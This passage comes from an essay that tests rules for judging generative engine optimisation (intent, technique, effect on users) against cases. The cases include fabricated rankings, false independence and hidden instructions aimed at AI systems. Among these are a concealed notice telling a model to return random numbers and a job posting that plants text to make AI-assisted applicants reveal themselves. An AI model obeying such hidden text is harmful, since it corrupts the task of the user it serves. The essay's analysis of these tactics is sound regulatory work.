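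| A hidden notice telling AI scrapers not to copy personal data | Passes | Fails, because the text is hidden | The user may lose information but someone else keeps their privacy |
| A job posting that asks AI applicants to reveal themselves | Passes | Fails if the request is hidden | The applicant would probably object |

The rewritten page shows why intent is a poor test on its own. Everyone who writes a clear headline wants readers or search engines to notice it. The finished page doesn't show how much the author cared about either, and filters also struggle to tell the two motives apart. A test based on technique would allow the page, which seems right as long as the owner checks that the model hasn't added statistics or removed doubts. If the page then takes space from better sources, the search company should fix its ranking, because the owner hasn't done anything a user could fairly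 call deceptive.

For the "best of" list, the facts about ownership matter most. A firm that ranks itself first on its own website, under its own name and with real criteria, is advertising openly. If an engine repeats this as an unattributed "top-rated", the mistake is the engine's. Baifu went beyond legitimate optimisation when it made up its scores. Bailyn's method is harder to classify. A rule against hidden text and false statements would miss it, so a good technique rule should also forbid false independence, where one seller's advertising appears as the opinion of several companies. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, gives four tests of legality, which are truthfulness, legitimacy, proportionality and transparency. Bailyn's blogs would probably fail the transparency test unless they disclose the arrangement.

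The same test applies to the white-hat vendor that buries complaints. Each positive article may be true, but a customer who asks about service will probably get a misleading answer. Chen Bing and Zhu would examine the whole campaign for systematic deception, even if no single article is clearly false.

The privacy notice is the opposite case, because it breaks the technique rule but few people would call its author a manipulator. Google's ban may not apply to it, since the ban covers text hidden solely to manipulate search engines. A test based on the user's reaction also gives a poor answer. Someone looking for a stranger's home address would certainly object to the notice, but the stranger's interest should count for more. That doesn't excuse everything site owners do in the name of protection. A notice that asks software not to copy a biography limits the use of the owner's material, while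 one that tells a model to return random numbers spoils the work of a person who may only have wanted a summary. A visible notice would make the same request without deceiving anyone.

Whether it is fair to hide an instruction for AI in a job posting depends on what the employer does with the result. An applicant who sends out hundreds of unread AI-written applications has little right to conceal their use of AI. Someone who only used a model to correct their grammar has more reason to complain if the hidden instruction leads to an automatic rejection. Screen readers also read out white text on a white background, so a blind applicant may follow the instruction in good faith. An employer could avoid most of these problems by openly requiring applicants to disclose AI use, and by treating a response to the hidden instruction as a reason to look at the application again.

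The tests are most useful at different stages. False claims, false independence and commands that hijack a user's task are visible in the text or in the contracts behind it, so a platform or regulator can prohibit them without proving that an engine was fooled. Testing the effect on users is better suited to judging truthful campaigns that harm through the overall impression they give, and to setting the size of a penalty. Intent matters most for deciding who pays the penalty. A client who ordered fake ratings deserves a heavier fine than one whose vendor invented them without asking.
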